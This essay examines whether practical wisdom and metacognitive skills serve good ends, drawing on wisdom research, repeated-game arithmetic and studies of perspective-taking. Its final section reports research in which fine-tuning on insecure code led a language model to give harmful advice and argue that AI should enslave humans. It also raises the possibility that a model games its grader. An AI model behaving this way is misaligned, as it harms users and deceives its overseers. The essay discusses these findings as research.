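The wisdom need not all be in the AI system itself. Karlan and Allen (2022), in *Engineered wisdom for learning machines*, look for it mainly in the people who design, sell and use such systems. They define practical wisdom mainly as broad knowledge and skill, together with enough metacognitive awareness to plan around one's own limits and those of the environment. They take no position on how much morality must be part of wisdom.

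Their opening example is a crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. A self-driving Uber car hit and killed a woman who was crossing a highway with her bicycle, away from any crosswalk. The software tried several times to classify her, but never recognised her as a pedestrian and did not try to avoid her. The employee who was supposed to supervise the car had mostly been looking at her phone, because the car had been driving well.

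A checkpoint like the one Johnson and colleagues propose might have made the car brake when it could not classify the object. Karlan and Allen focus more on the people. The designers knew that the software could fail, and should have foreseen that hours of successful driving would make a supervisor bored and too trusting. Better calibration could even worsen this boredom and excess trust, since a system that rarely fails gives its supervisor little practice in noticing failures.

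Karlan and Allen recommend low-risk workspaces where people can test a system's limits and make mistakes. These would provide some of the feedback on outcomes that ordinary use lacks. For example, a bank could give loan officers an algorithm's recommendations on old applications and then reveal which borrowers repaid. The officers would learn when to overrule the algorithm and could see whether its errors were more common for some groups. Karlan and Allen recognise that it would take a separate test to show whether the officers used this skill in their actual work.

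The approach has become harder to apply since 2022. A loan officer can review one recommendation at a time, but someone who supervises an AI agent through a day's work cannot check every step and has to rely more on the agent to recognise when it needs help. Practice on old loans is also incomplete, because the bank never learned whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

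## Whether the skills can serve any ends

The skills in perspectival metacognition seem able to serve good or bad ends. Similarly, loan officers who learn when to overrule an algorithm could use that skill to treat borrowers more fairly, or to find people who will accept an unfair interest rate and keep paying. Some wisdom researchers reply that people who think far enough ahead and take others into account will cooperate even if they care only about themselves. This is true when the people they might exploit can notice and retaliate, but often not otherwise.

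### A manipulator with good metacognition

The Machiavellian manipulators that Lees and Young describe have strong metacognition but weak moral aspirations. People with strong moral aspirations but weak metacognition mean well but do harm. If these two halves of the common wisdom model are independent, a teacher would have to train both, because practicing one would not improve the other.

A fraudster who sells worthless bonds to retired people can use five of the six skills that Johnson and colleagues list, without any concern for his victims. He might realise how little he knows about pensions, ask a former bank clerk how customers check an offer, and trust her advice over his own hunch. He might notice that a recent widow needs a different approach from a retired accountant. He might also imagine that one of them has called the police and work out what gave him away.

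It is less clear whether the sixth skill, viewpoint balancing, can serve any end. The fraudster knows that his victims' interests conflict with his, and he may steal too little from each to make a lawsuit worthwhile. This fits Johnson and colleagues' definition, since he has recognised conflicting interests and integrated them into one decision. A definition that excluded him would have to require some concern for the victims for their own sake, which would be a moral aim.

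Lees and Young suspect that theory of mind connects the two halves, because people need it to judge whether an action harms someone. But the fraudster understands that the widow will suffer and doesn't mind enough to stop.

### Cleverness and practical wisdom

Aristotle distinguished cleverness (*deinotes*), which a fraudster and a wise judge can both have, from practical wisdom (*phronesis*), which only the judge has. As Kristjánsson and colleagues explain, cleverness is the ability to find the actions that achieve whatever goal a person has. It deserves praise if the goal is good, but if the goal is bad, "cleverness is unscrupulousness". Practical wisdom is the kind of cleverness that concerns ethical character.

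Kristjánsson and colleagues divide practical wisdom into four functions. A wise person notices what is ethically important in a situation, weighs virtues such as honesty and compassion when they conflict, and brings her emotions into line with her judgement. She also has a "blueprint", an understanding of what matters in a flourishing life, which gives her a reason to do the rest. They consider perspectival metacognition "inert" without such a motive. Someone who takes other people's perspectives can learn how they see a situation, but not which view of it is appropriate.

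For this reason they welcome the moral half of the common wisdom model, although they find it vague. Johnson and colleagues use a definition of wisdom for AI that leaves this half out. By Aristotle's standard, that definition describes a reflective kind of cleverness.

*Promoting human development through virtue* (Villacís and Vaccarezza, 2025) describes the blueprint as the most complex and admittedly controversial part of the model. The blueprint's developers currently assess it with measures of moral identity, which is roughly how central being a moral person is to someone's self-image. A high score may not show that a person's ends are good, since an inquisitor who burned heretics to save souls might also have scored very highly.

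### What scholars disagree about

Even the researchers who developed the common wisdom model disagreed about its moral part. According to Kristjánsson and colleagues, Monika Ardelt wanted a clearer focus on compassionate love, while Justin Brienza doubted that wisdom requires moral grounding even in theory. Grossmann took a position between them and called the moral part underspecified.

The 135 scholars in Grossmann's 2021 survey were similarly divided. Almost half considered morality necessary for wisdom, and about a quarter considered it a precursor. About one in six thought wisdom is sufficient for morality, and very few thought morality is sufficient for wisdom. Most of the moral philosophers and wisdom researchers considered morality necessary, but social psychologists, personality psychologists and cognitive scientists were less likely to.

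Some of this disagreement is about how to define wisdom. In written comments from 77 of the scholars, those who considered morality necessary were more likely to describe it as a part of wisdom, while those who didn't were more likely to say that wisdom leads to morality. Someone who makes morality part of the definition would refuse to call the fraudster wise, but could agree that he has every metacognitive skill. Someone who thinks that wisdom leads to morality is making a prediction, which could be refuted by finding enough wise people who commit fraud. The survey therefore can't show whether the skills are neutral, however many scholars consider morality necessary.

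Of the 92 scholars who answered a question about intentions and actions, more than half said that wisdom depends on moral intentions, and somewhat fewer than half said that it depends on moral actions. Someone who treats other people well for selfish reasons could meet the second condition but not the first.

### Cooperation without moral commitments

Kachhiyapatel and Grossmann (2025), in *The moral blueprint is not necessary for STEM wisdom*, argue that such a person can be wise. They ask whether students of science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) must learn a moral code to become wise, and conclude that metacognitive skills matter instead. They regard prosocial behaviour, which benefits others, as a result of wise judgement or something that reinforces it.

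Three of their four lines of evidence do little to answer the worry about the fraudster. They point out that people who moralise heavily tend to reject scientific claims and hold polarised or extreme views. This is a reason to distrust moral certainty, but someone can care about other people without being certain about much. They also argue that moral values often compete, so people need metacognition to balance them for the common good. This shows that morality needs metacognition, but a person trying to serve the common good already has a moral aim.

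Their observation that many scientific fields demand wisdom but have little to do with morality better supports the case for neutrality. An astronomer deciding whether to spend ten years on a risky instrument needs to know the limits of her knowledge, whatever her morals. But if the skill doesn't require moral aims, people with bad aims can use it too.

The remaining evidence comes from "folk theorems" in economics, which concern games that the same players play repeatedly. They show that selfish players can keep cooperating if each expects to lose more from the other's retaliation than they would gain by cheating. *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind* (Kleiman-Weiner et al., 2025) describes two ways this can happen. People who meet repeatedly can help those who have helped them, and people can help those with a reputation for helping when others are watching.

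Kachhiyapatel and Grossmann argue that metacognitive skills such as integrating perspectives and balancing long-term with short-term goals can produce prosocial behaviour in this way. They also discuss the objection about Machiavellian manipulators, to which the folk theorems suggest an answer. A manipulator who thought ahead would see that manipulation is against their own interests, so anyone who cheats for a quick gain has poor metacognition. Grossmann's survey report includes the similar idea that a selfish decision-maker may cooperate in the long term to avoid punishment.

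Weststrate and Glück (2026), in *Could You Patent the Sun?*, take a different view. They connect wisdom in STEM with the greater good and list concern with productivity, notoriety and profit among the obstacles to it. Their title recalls Jonas Salk's reply in 1955 when an interviewer asked who owned the patent on his polio vaccine. A company could carefully study the perspectives of patients, rivals and regulators, then patent a vaccine and charge as much as frightened parents would pay. If wisdom needs no moral aim, the company is unwise only if this policy eventually loses money.

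### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

The prisoner's dilemma is the standard game for studying this question. Suppose a shopkeeper buys cheese from a farmer every month. She can pay in full or invent a reason to pay less, and he can deliver good or poor cheese. Neither knows what the other will do until the exchange is over. The first number in each cell is her payoff, and the second is his.

| | He delivers good cheese | He delivers poor cheese |
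|---|---|---|
| She pays in full | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| She underpays | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If they trade only once, then whatever he does, she does better by underpaying (5 rather than 3, or 1 rather than 0). The same reasoning applies to him, so two selfish traders end up with 1 each.

Now suppose they trade indefinitely, and a point next month is worth *w* points to her today, where *w* is between 0 and 1. This weight can represent her patience or the chance that the trade will continue. The farmer delivers good cheese until she underpays once, and poor cheese forever after. If she always pays in full, her total is

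3 + 3*w* + 3*w*² + … = 3/(1 − *w*)

If she underpays, she gets 5 now and 1 in every later month:

5 + *w* + *w*² + … = 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*)

Multiplying both totals by 1 − *w* shows that honesty is at least as good when 3 ≥ 5 − 4*w*, which means

*w* ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5

With a weight of 0.8, honesty is worth 15 points to her and cheating 9. With a weight of 0.3, honesty is worth about 4.3 and cheating 5.4.

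She can reach this conclusion without caring about the farmer, so Kachhiyapatel and Grossmann are right that cooperation does not require a moral commitment. Metacognition can also help her reach it. If her weight is 0.8 and she cheats because she never considered how he would react, she has made a mistake by her own standards, which better perspective-taking would correct. But if her weight really is 0.3, cheating is not a mistake. Like the hurried doctor who never consults anyone, she has applied the right procedure to priorities that other people may dislike.

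Kristjánsson and colleagues would call her honesty prosocial rather than moral, because a moral action must be done for the right reasons. The distinction matters once the farmer's threat disappears.

### Victims who cannot retaliate

The farmer's threat may be weak. If her monthly payoff after he retaliates is *p* instead of 1, she needs a weight of at least (5 − 3)/(5 − *p*) to stay honest.

| Her monthly payoff once he retaliates | Weight she needs to stay honest |
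|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.67 |
| 2.5 | 0.80 |
| 3 or more | No weight is enough |

Suppose he has no other buyer and a loan to repay. He can only make the cheese slightly worse, so after the first month, underpaying him keeps earning her 4 points. That is more than the 3 she gets from honesty, so she never has a selfish reason to stop.

When he can't leave, foresight makes matters worse, because the more she cares about the future, the more she gains by exploiting him instead of being honest. With a weight of 0.5, exploiting him earns her 9 points and honesty earns her 6, a difference of 3. With a weight of 0.9, the totals are 41 and 30, a difference of 11.

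He may also fail to notice. Suppose she invents deductions for spoiled cheese, and the chance that he sees through any one of them is *q*. He retaliates as strongly as in the original game, but only if he finds out. A single false deduction gains her 2 points now and puts 2 points at risk in every later month, with probability *q*. Honesty is at least as good when

2*q* × *w*/(1 − *w*) ≥ 2, or *w* ≥ 1/(1 + *q*)

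If he is certain to find out, she needs a weight of 0.5, as before. If the chance is 25%, she needs 0.8, and if it is 10%, about 0.91.

Perspective-taking can therefore help her see what she would lose if he retaliated, which favours honesty. It can also help her predict which deductions he will believe, which lowers *q* and favours fraud. The second effect is larger for the manipulator Lees and Young describe, who may have excellent foresight.

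Reputation protects some victims who can't retaliate. Cheating hurts the buyer's business again if other farmers refuse to sell to her, but they will do so only if they hear about the deductions and care. A lender who overcharges only recent immigrants may keep an excellent reputation with everyone else. In such cases good treatment has to come from something other than fear of retaliation. *Social preferences under the shadow of the future* uses experiments to study when concern for others makes a difference even in repeated games.

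### Stable arrangements that are unfair

Even when both sides can retaliate, cooperation is only one possible result. If the shopkeeper and the farmer each expect the other to cheat every month, neither can gain by being honest alone, since that would earn 0 instead of 1. Permanent cheating is therefore also an equilibrium, a pattern in which neither player can do better by changing only their own behaviour. Folk theorems show that players who are patient enough can sustain a very wide range of patterns, as long as each player gets more than they would under permanent punishment.

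Some of these patterns are exploitative. Suppose she underpays every second month, he always delivers good cheese, and any departure makes both of them cheat from then on. She averages 4 points a month and he averages 1.5, which is still more than the 1 he would get if they both cheated.

If both have a weight of 0.9, he does best to put up with the arrangement. He is most tempted to cheat in a month when she is due to pay in full. If he delivered poor cheese then, he would get 5 points that month and 1 in each later month, worth 14 in total, while going along with the arrangement is worth about 15.8.

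If his weight were 0.6, cheating would be worth 6.5 and going along only about 4.7, so the arrangement would collapse. Fair trade needs a weight of only 0.5, so it could survive at either level. In this example, a more far-sighted farmer is easier to exploit.

Foresight does not ensure that the players settle on the fair pattern either. The shopkeeper prefers the exploitative one, and if she can convince the farmer that she will insist on it, his best response is to accept. Anyone who objects that he deserves better has to appeal to a standard of fairness, which brings back the dispute about how to weigh two people's interests.

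### Revising one's ends

The calculations so far treat each player's ends as fixed, but a reflective person might question hers. Some philosophers think that self-control and planning help people achieve their goals, and that wisdom adds the ability to set and revise their idea of what it means to live well. On this view, a fraudster who has never questioned his love of money lacks the most important part of wisdom.

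Whether reasoning can shape a person's ultimate ends is an old dispute. Kristjánsson and colleagues contrast Aristotle with a view they associate with David Hume, that ultimate ends come from desires people do not choose by reasoning. On their reading of Aristotle, people first pick up good desires uncritically from their upbringing, and later deliberate and choose virtue for its own sake. Kristjánsson and colleagues regard the resulting desires as new ones rather than the old ones with a better justification.

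Revising a goal requires some standard for judging it. When one goal serves another, the larger goal provides a clear standard. For example, a father who works every weekend to give his children a good life may notice that they hardly know him, and decide to work less.

"Living well" is much harder to check, because a single day provides very little evidence about whether someone's whole life is going well. People can make this easier by working on narrower aims, such as being patient or keeping promises, where they can see their progress. But they must first decide that these aims are part of living well. The fraudster could practise ruthlessness just as diligently and get clear feedback on his progress.

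Consistency doesn't determine what the fraudster should do, just as it didn't for the doctor who was unsure about deceiving her patient. If he notices that his pity for the widow conflicts with his greed, he can become consistent by giving up fraud or by training himself to stop feeling pity.

Facts can help a fraudster if his goal depends on a mistake. If he wants money because he believes it will make his daughter respect him, her contempt may change his mind. A fraudster who simply enjoys deceiving people has made no such mistake.

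Lapsley (2025), in *The Moral Purpose of Higher Education*, gives universities two separate tasks. One is to help students acquire ethical frameworks for "strong evaluation" of their aspirations, motives and life choices. Strong evaluation means asking whether a desire is worth having, as well as how strong it is. The other task is to equip them with the metacognitive features of moral wisdom.

It makes sense to separate the skills from the ends they serve. A student can use metacognition to notice that an ambition deserves scrutiny, but she judges the ambition by her own moral framework. A devout Catholic and a committed utilitarian could be equally skilled at revising their goals, yet disagree more after revising them than before.

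### Strategies in place of values

These arguments bear on whether wise AI could be an alternative to alignment, as Johnson and colleagues suggested in 2024, or only an addition to it, the option they put first in 2026. As an alternative, the skills alone would have to keep a system from pursuing bad ends, whereas as an addition they would only have to help a system with acceptable ends avoid mistakes. The repeated game supports treating them as an addition much better than it supports treating them as an alternative.

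Johnson and colleagues give a good reason for the addition. People leave many assumptions unspoken when they state a goal, and a system needs something like common sense to fill them in. If someone asks for the cheapest possible kitchen, a wise system will infer that it should still have a sink. But a system with this skill can also fill in the unspoken assumptions of a fraudster who asks for a list of people with savings and no close relatives.

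They also want governments, markets and other institutions to guide the behaviour of AI systems, as they do for people. In the cheese example, good institutions would make underpayment easier to detect and less profitable. This is sensible, but it works only if the institutions can discover what a system has done and impose a penalty that matters to it. A selfish system that could evade the institutions would be in the same position as the shopkeeper whose supplier can't retaliate.

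Johnson and colleagues would build in strategies instead of values, but these include object-level strategies, many of which contain values. Their examples of rules of thumb include giving priority to family relationships and deferring to elders. Even "avoid the worst case" reflects an attitude to risk that an entrepreneur might reject. A developer who builds in such rules has chosen values, although the choice may be less obvious than if she had written them as goals.

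Under the bias toward inaction, any one norm can block an action, so adding norms can greatly reduce what the system is allowed to do. Suppose each norm objects to 10% of possible actions, independently of the others. With five norms, the system is allowed to carry out about 59% of them (0.9⁵). With 20 norms, the share falls to about 12%. Real norms overlap, so the decline would be slower, but whoever draws up the list still has a great deal of influence.

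Someone must also decide what counts as inaction. Suppose a bank's AI system detects that the widow is about to send her savings to the fraudster. Under one norm, blocking the payment would harm her by overriding her choice. Under another, letting it through would harm her by leaving her unprotected. If payments go through automatically unless the system intervenes, the bias toward inaction lets the money go. If the system has to approve every payment, the same bias keeps the money in her account. The norms and the facts are the same in both cases, so the outcome depends on how an engineer designed the payment process.

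*Architectural Wisdom* (2026) argues from a set of cases that wisdom differs from both harmlessness and formal authorisation. The widow's payment illustrates both points. She has authorised it, and any interference would do some harm by the standard of people who put her freedom first. A wise bank clerk might still delay the payment for a day, put up with her annoyance and ask her to telephone her son. To do the same, an AI system would need permission to act against one of the norms on its list, and someone would have to decide which one.

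## Whether acquiring the skills changes ends

Learning a skill that can serve any end may still change the learner's own ends. Someone who practises seeing quarrels through other people's eyes might come to care more about those people, even though a fraudster could use the same practice to choose his victims. Several studies link wise reasoning with generosity and cooperation, but most of this evidence comes from measuring the skills rather than teaching them. When researchers have prompted people to use the skills, the effects on how much they gave have been small, indirect or undetectable.

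### What would count as a change of ends

Suppose a fraudster takes a course in perspective-taking and stops cheating widows. He could have any of several reasons.

| Why he stopped | Did his ends change? | How to find out |
|---|---|---|
| He realised that victims' relatives often call the police | No, he learned about consequences | See whether he starts again when nobody can trace him |
| He always disliked hurting people but avoided thinking about it | No, a concern he already had now affects his choices | See whether the course also works on people without that concern |
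| He learned what his teachers like to hear | No, he may not even have stopped | Watch what he does when he thinks nobody will know |
| He came to care about the widows for their own sake | Yes | See whether the change passes the other tests and lasts |

Some people would also call the second case a change of ends, since he now acts for the widows' sake. But the distinction matters to a teacher, because a course that only reminds students of concern they already have won't help a student who has none.

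### Giving in a one-off game

Selfish people may cooperate with partners they will meet again, so a better test of ends uses strangers who won't. *Wise Deliberation Sustains Cooperation* (Grossmann, Brienza and Bobocel, 2017) used an online public goods game with such strangers. Each participant received 40 cents and joined an anonymous group of four. Participants could keep their money or contribute any part of it to a common pot, which the researchers doubled and divided equally among the four.

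For each cent a player contributes, she gets half a cent back and the other three get 1.5 cents between them. If she values a cent for someone else *a* times as much as a cent for herself, contributing is worthwhile to her when 1.5*a* ≥ 0.5, which means *a* ≥ 1/3.

If her *a* is 0.5, she should contribute everything. But if she overlooks the doubling, she will expect each cent she contributes to return only a quarter of a cent to her and three-quarters to the others combined. Contributing then seems worthwhile only if *a* is at least 1, so she keeps her money. If reflection makes her notice the doubling, her contribution will rise from nothing to 40 cents without any change in how much she cares about the others. The researchers screened participants for reading comprehension, so this mistake probably doesn't explain their results, but other overlooked considerations could have the same effect.

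The first experiment measured wise reasoning in 634 people, who rated 22 statements about how they had handled a difficult experience with a friend. Some participants had to decide how much to contribute within 10 seconds, some had to wait at least 10 seconds, and the rest had no time instruction. People with higher wise-reasoning scores contributed more only in the group that had to wait. This suggests that stopping to think brought out a concern for others that wise reasoners already had. However, the researchers assigned only the waiting time, not wise reasoning, so some other characteristic of the high scorers may explain the result.

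Two further experiments prompted people to take an observer's viewpoint, which is one part of wise reasoning. In one, 547 people thought about their decision using either "I" or their own name and third-person pronouns. In the other, 464 people saw a banner above the survey with the words "bird's-eye view" or "here and now". People who took longer to decide contributed less in the "I" and "here and now" groups, but decision time made no detectable difference to contributions in the observer groups.

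The researchers assigned the viewpoint at random, so it probably caused this difference between the groups. But people mostly chose how long to take, and those who hesitate may be less generous to begin with. In the banner experiment, the researchers also told some participants to wait at least 10 seconds, which had no detectable direct effect on contributions under either banner. The results therefore suggest that an observer's viewpoint may keep slow deciders from giving less, but they are much weaker evidence that it makes people more generous in general.

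It is also uncertain how strongly deliberation reduces cooperation. Everett, Ingbretsen and colleagues (2017) found in *Deliberation Erodes Cooperative Behavior* that it reduces cooperation even with competing groups, but studies of time pressure have had mixed results.

Participants in the banner experiment also listed the factors that had guided their decision. Those who saw "here and now" used more words about anxiety. Among those who had to wait, "bird's-eye view" led to more words about morality, and people who used such words contributed more. The banners probably affected which of their existing concerns participants thought about, since a banner is unlikely to give anyone a new moral commitment within a minute or so.

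### Donations in nine countries

A much larger study measured the skills in 13,500 people across nine European countries. The researchers preregistered it, filing their plan in advance under the title *Wise Reasoning and Prosocial Behavior*. Their stated aim was to find out whether wise reasoning promotes prosocial behaviour. Participants decided how much of €100 to donate to an organisation that builds small electricity grids in villages without power. The researchers carried out one in every 100 decisions and paid those participants whatever they had not donated.

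*Wisdom to give*, a recent preprint about the study, reports that people with more perspectival metacognition donated more and were more prosocial in everyday life. *Wisdom and Prosocial Behavior* (Andor, Grossmann and colleagues, 2024), which appears to be an earlier version, gives detailed figures. The table shows how much higher each behaviour was, in standard deviations, when the wise-reasoning score was one standard deviation higher. The scores come from 3,527 people who rated ten statements about a recent conflict. Both columns adjust for gender, age, education and income.

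| Behaviour | Association with wise reasoning | After also adjusting for trust, values and related traits |
|---|---|---|
| Donation in the experiment | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Giving blood | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Voting | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Regular volunteering | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Belonging to an environmental group | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Following pandemic rules | 0.21 | 0.11 |

These associations are consistent but small. Wise reasoning accounted for only 0.6% of the variation in donations that the other factors left unexplained.

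Some of the association may come from people who want to look good and so exaggerate both how carefully they considered a friend's opinion and how often they volunteer. This would help explain why the association is weaker for the donation, which involved money, than for volunteering. But people also reported their own voting and blood donations, and those associations are weak too. The donation was also not a demanding test, because with a one-in-100 chance of payment, each euro donated cost the donor one cent on average.

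In a second questionnaire, about 8,000 people reported what they had considered while deciding on the donation. Its association with the amount donated was stronger, at 0.13, but some of its statements are partly about generosity. For example, participants rated whether they had weighed their financial interests against a desire to "do good" and whether they had thought about the broad impact of their donation. They answered just after deciding, so someone who had given €80 had more reason to agree with both. The questionnaire about a past conflict largely avoids this problem, so its weaker association is more informative.

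People who already care about others may try harder to understand them. The last column of the table partly tests this, because it adjusts for agreement with statements such as "The well-being of my coworkers is important to me". The adjustment reduced the associations by 30% to 47%. The remaining associations could be an effect of the skills, or of concern for others that these statements didn't measure. The adjustment could also hide part of the skills' effect, if wise reasoning makes people care more about their coworkers.

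According to *Wisdom to give*, the link was strongest among people with more income and education, and among those who included strangers in their sense of self. This fits the idea that the skills help people act on concern they already have, if they can afford to. But the analysis was exploratory, so another study would have to confirm the finding.

The study also included a randomised experiment. Before deciding, a quarter of the participants reflected on the role of the grids. Half considered how electricity would change villagers' lives, and the remaining quarter imagined living in the village and considered how electricity would change their own lives. Compared with reflecting on the grids' role, thinking about the villagers raised wise-reasoning scores by 0.07 standard deviations and donations by 0.01, which is indistinguishable from zero.

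Andor and colleagues infer that generosity goes with a stable tendency to reason wisely, and that brief prompts may not increase generosity. The experiment was too weak to show whether prompts have an effect. Even if the entire association of 0.13 were causal, raising wise reasoning by 0.07 would raise donations by only 0.07 × 0.13, or about 0.009 standard deviations. An 80% chance of detecting that would have required well over half a million participants. The result is therefore compatible with wise reasoning increasing generosity and with its having no effect.

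### Feelings about other groups

Brienza, Kung and Chao (2021), in *Wise reasoning, intergroup positivity, and attitude polarization across contexts*, studied people on opposite sides of public disputes, such as protesters and non-protesters in Hong Kong. In five surveys, people who reasoned more wisely about a dispute felt more warmly towards the other side. When most of the data were combined, the correlation was 0.21, so wise reasoning accounted for about 4% of the variation in warmth.

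Perspective-taking alone had less consistent results. In a survey at a Canadian university, heterosexual Christians who generally took other people's perspectives felt more warmly towards gay people. Lesbian, gay and bisexual participants who did so felt more warmly towards their own group, but not detectably warmer towards Christians. The skill can evidently be associated with warmth towards different groups, depending on who has it.

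The researchers then tested whether a short online exercise could change such feelings. In 2018 they randomly assigned 776 white British and American participants to an exercise in wise reasoning or to no exercise, and asked them about immigrants. The exercise raised the average wise-reasoning score from 3.18 to 3.52 on a five-point scale. It also slightly narrowed the gap between people's feelings towards their own group and towards immigrants.

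However, the exercise had no reliable direct effect on donations to charities for new immigrants, willingness to meet immigrants or support for hostile policies. Slightly fewer people may have signed up to volunteer. People with a smaller gap in feelings donated more, and the researchers used this to calculate an indirect effect of the exercise on donations. This is weak evidence that the exercise increased giving, because they randomly assigned only the exercise, and people who already sympathised with immigrants would have both a smaller gap and a reason to donate.

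In 2020, during the coronavirus pandemic, the researchers asked 791 white Americans to rate Chinese and Asian people. Those who did the exercise gave an average rating of 66.5 out of 100, compared with 62.9 among the others. Some of the others had answered different questions about the situation, so that the researchers could check whether any kind of reflection would work equally well. The results only weakly supported the prediction that the exercise would narrow the gap between groups.

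Warmer feelings don't necessarily reflect a change in ends. Someone who stops blaming her Asian neighbours for a virus has corrected a false belief, and she may always have wanted to treat innocent people well. To isolate a change of ends, researchers could tell participants exactly what a donation would do for its recipients, then see whether people who had done the exercise gave more.

### Creativity and intelligence

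If wise reasoning improved people's ends, people would presumably use their other abilities more kindly. Jingmin Zhang, Yuling Wang and Liuqing Tian tested a version of this idea in two studies, which Dolan (2026) describes in *New psychology research reveals that wisdom acts as a moral compass*.

In the first study, 132 people wrote about how they would handle difficult situations, such as a graduating student's quarrel with parents over travel plans. The researchers divided them into groups high and low in wise thinking, then asked how willing they would be to share a limited supply of oxygen with a stranger in a submarine. More creative people were less willing to share, but only in the low group.

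The second study gave 801 people questionnaires about wisdom, creativity and consideration for others in everyday life, such as letting someone else choose first. More creative people were more considerate, but only among those who scored high on wisdom. This wisdom measure includes moral virtues such as fairness and benevolence. Creative people who are also benevolent would be expected to be considerate, so the result is little evidence of what the metacognitive skills do without the virtues.

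Neither study found a consistent pattern of this kind for intelligence, although Wang had expected one for social intelligence. The researchers suggest that creativity is more open-ended than intelligence, so values can guide it more easily. That is possible, but a person whose ends had improved would have reason to use both abilities differently, so the missing effect is mild evidence against a general change of ends. Both studies measured wisdom without trying to teach it, and they asked people how they would behave instead of observing what they did.

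### Taking a competitor's perspective

Perspective-taking can also make people behave more selfishly. Epley, Caruso and Bazerman (2006), in *When perspective taking increases taking*, studied groups that had to share limited resources. As the Program on Negotiation's *The Darker Side of Perspective Taking* explains, half the participants said how much it would be fair for them to take, while the other half first considered what would be fair for everyone else. Those who considered the others said a smaller share would be fair for themselves, but then took more. The effect was weaker when people were cooperating.

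Caruso, Epley and Bazerman (2006), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly of Perspective Taking in Groups*, offer an explanation. People who think about their competitors' point of view may expect the competitors to be selfish, and then act selfishly themselves. For example, suppose four neighbours share 100 buckets of water, and one of them wants only to avoid getting less than the others. If she expects everyone to take 25 buckets, she takes 25. If thinking about her neighbours convinces her that each will try to take 35, she takes 35 too, although she has the same aim as before and still believes that 25 would be fair.

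Accurate perspective-taking can also discourage cooperation. In four other experiments, Caruso, Epley and Bazerman (2006) asked members of groups to consider what the others had contributed. Those who had done much of the work became less interested in working with the group again, perhaps because they noticed how little the others had done.

*From Glue to Gasoline*, a 2013 paper by Pierce and colleagues, extends the point to dishonesty. Its abstract calls perspective-taking a "relational amplifier" that strengthens helpful impulses between partners and defensive ones between competitors. In one experiment, participants thought about someone they had competed or cooperated with, then reported how many anagrams they had solved. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Dark Side of Empathy*, those who took a competitor's perspective were more likely to exaggerate their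 results than those who took a cooperator's.

Large preregistered replications would make these findings more convincing. If the findings hold up, they also complicate the case that perspective-taking makes people's ends more prosocial. Perspective-taking can apparently make people act more selfishly just by changing what they expect from others, so a change in expectations could also explain greater generosity after perspective-taking. Someone who expects her partners to be fair may give more without caring more about them.

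### What a model learns along with the skill

AI developers adjust a model directly, so training could change its ends much more than a one-minute prompt changes a person's. Training can also change behaviour far outside its subject. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o, then a leading language model, on 6,000 examples of an assistant supplying insecure code without mentioning the flaws. Afterwards, the model's answers on unrelated subjects sometimes included harmful advice or arguments that AI should enslave humans. On a selected set of questions, about 20% of its answers were like this, compared with none of the original model's.

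In another version of the training, the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, and the broad change did not appear. Both models learned to write insecure code, so the skill alone can't explain why one of them became hostile. The examples differed in what they implied about the assistant, which was deceiving users in one set and helping a teacher in the other.

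In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI later reported similar effects from training models on bad advice in other fields. Training on a few hundred good examples reversed the change. A model that calls for the enslavement of humans may therefore have learned to play a villain rather than acquired a lasting goal. It could still do harm while playing that role, for example if a bank used it to handle payments.

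Developers could run into the same problem when they teach a neutral skill. Suppose one model is trained on stories about a nurse who works out what frightened patients believe so that she can reassure them, and another on stories about a swindler who works out what his victims believe so that he can rob them. Both models could be asked the same questions ("Where does Amy think the money is?") and get the same scores, yet the first might become kinder and the second more deceitful. A developer who tested only the first model might wrongly conclude that perspective-taking makes AI systems kind.

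The human studies also may not apply to AI, because people bring their own concerns to reflection. Johnson and colleagues point out that shame and guilt discourage people from breaking promises, and that an AI system may lack these emotions. If reflection makes people kinder mainly by reminding them of what they already care about, it may not have that effect on a system without similar concerns. Language models do learn from human writing, and developers train many of them to be helpful, so they may have such concerns to draw on. But in that case the good ends would come from the earlier training rather than from the metacognitive skill.

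Neither the calibration experiments by Damani and colleagues nor the belief-tracking experiments by Zhong and colleagues tested what a model would do with its new ability.

Researchers could find out by training four copies of the same model. Two would answer the same factual questions, one with a reward for calibration and the other with a reward only for right answers. The other two would learn belief tracking, one from the stories about the nurse and the other from those about the swindler. Before and after training, each copy would make choices such as whether to move £500 from a customer's account to the bank's. The consequences would be fully stated, so more accurate beliefs couldn't explain a change in its choices. The researchers would also have to vary what the copies believed about the grader, since a reward-seeking model might choose whatever it expected the grader to like. If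 the two copies trained on factual questions diverged in their choices, the calibration reward would be the likely cause. If only the nurse and swindler copies diverged, the stories would be the cause.
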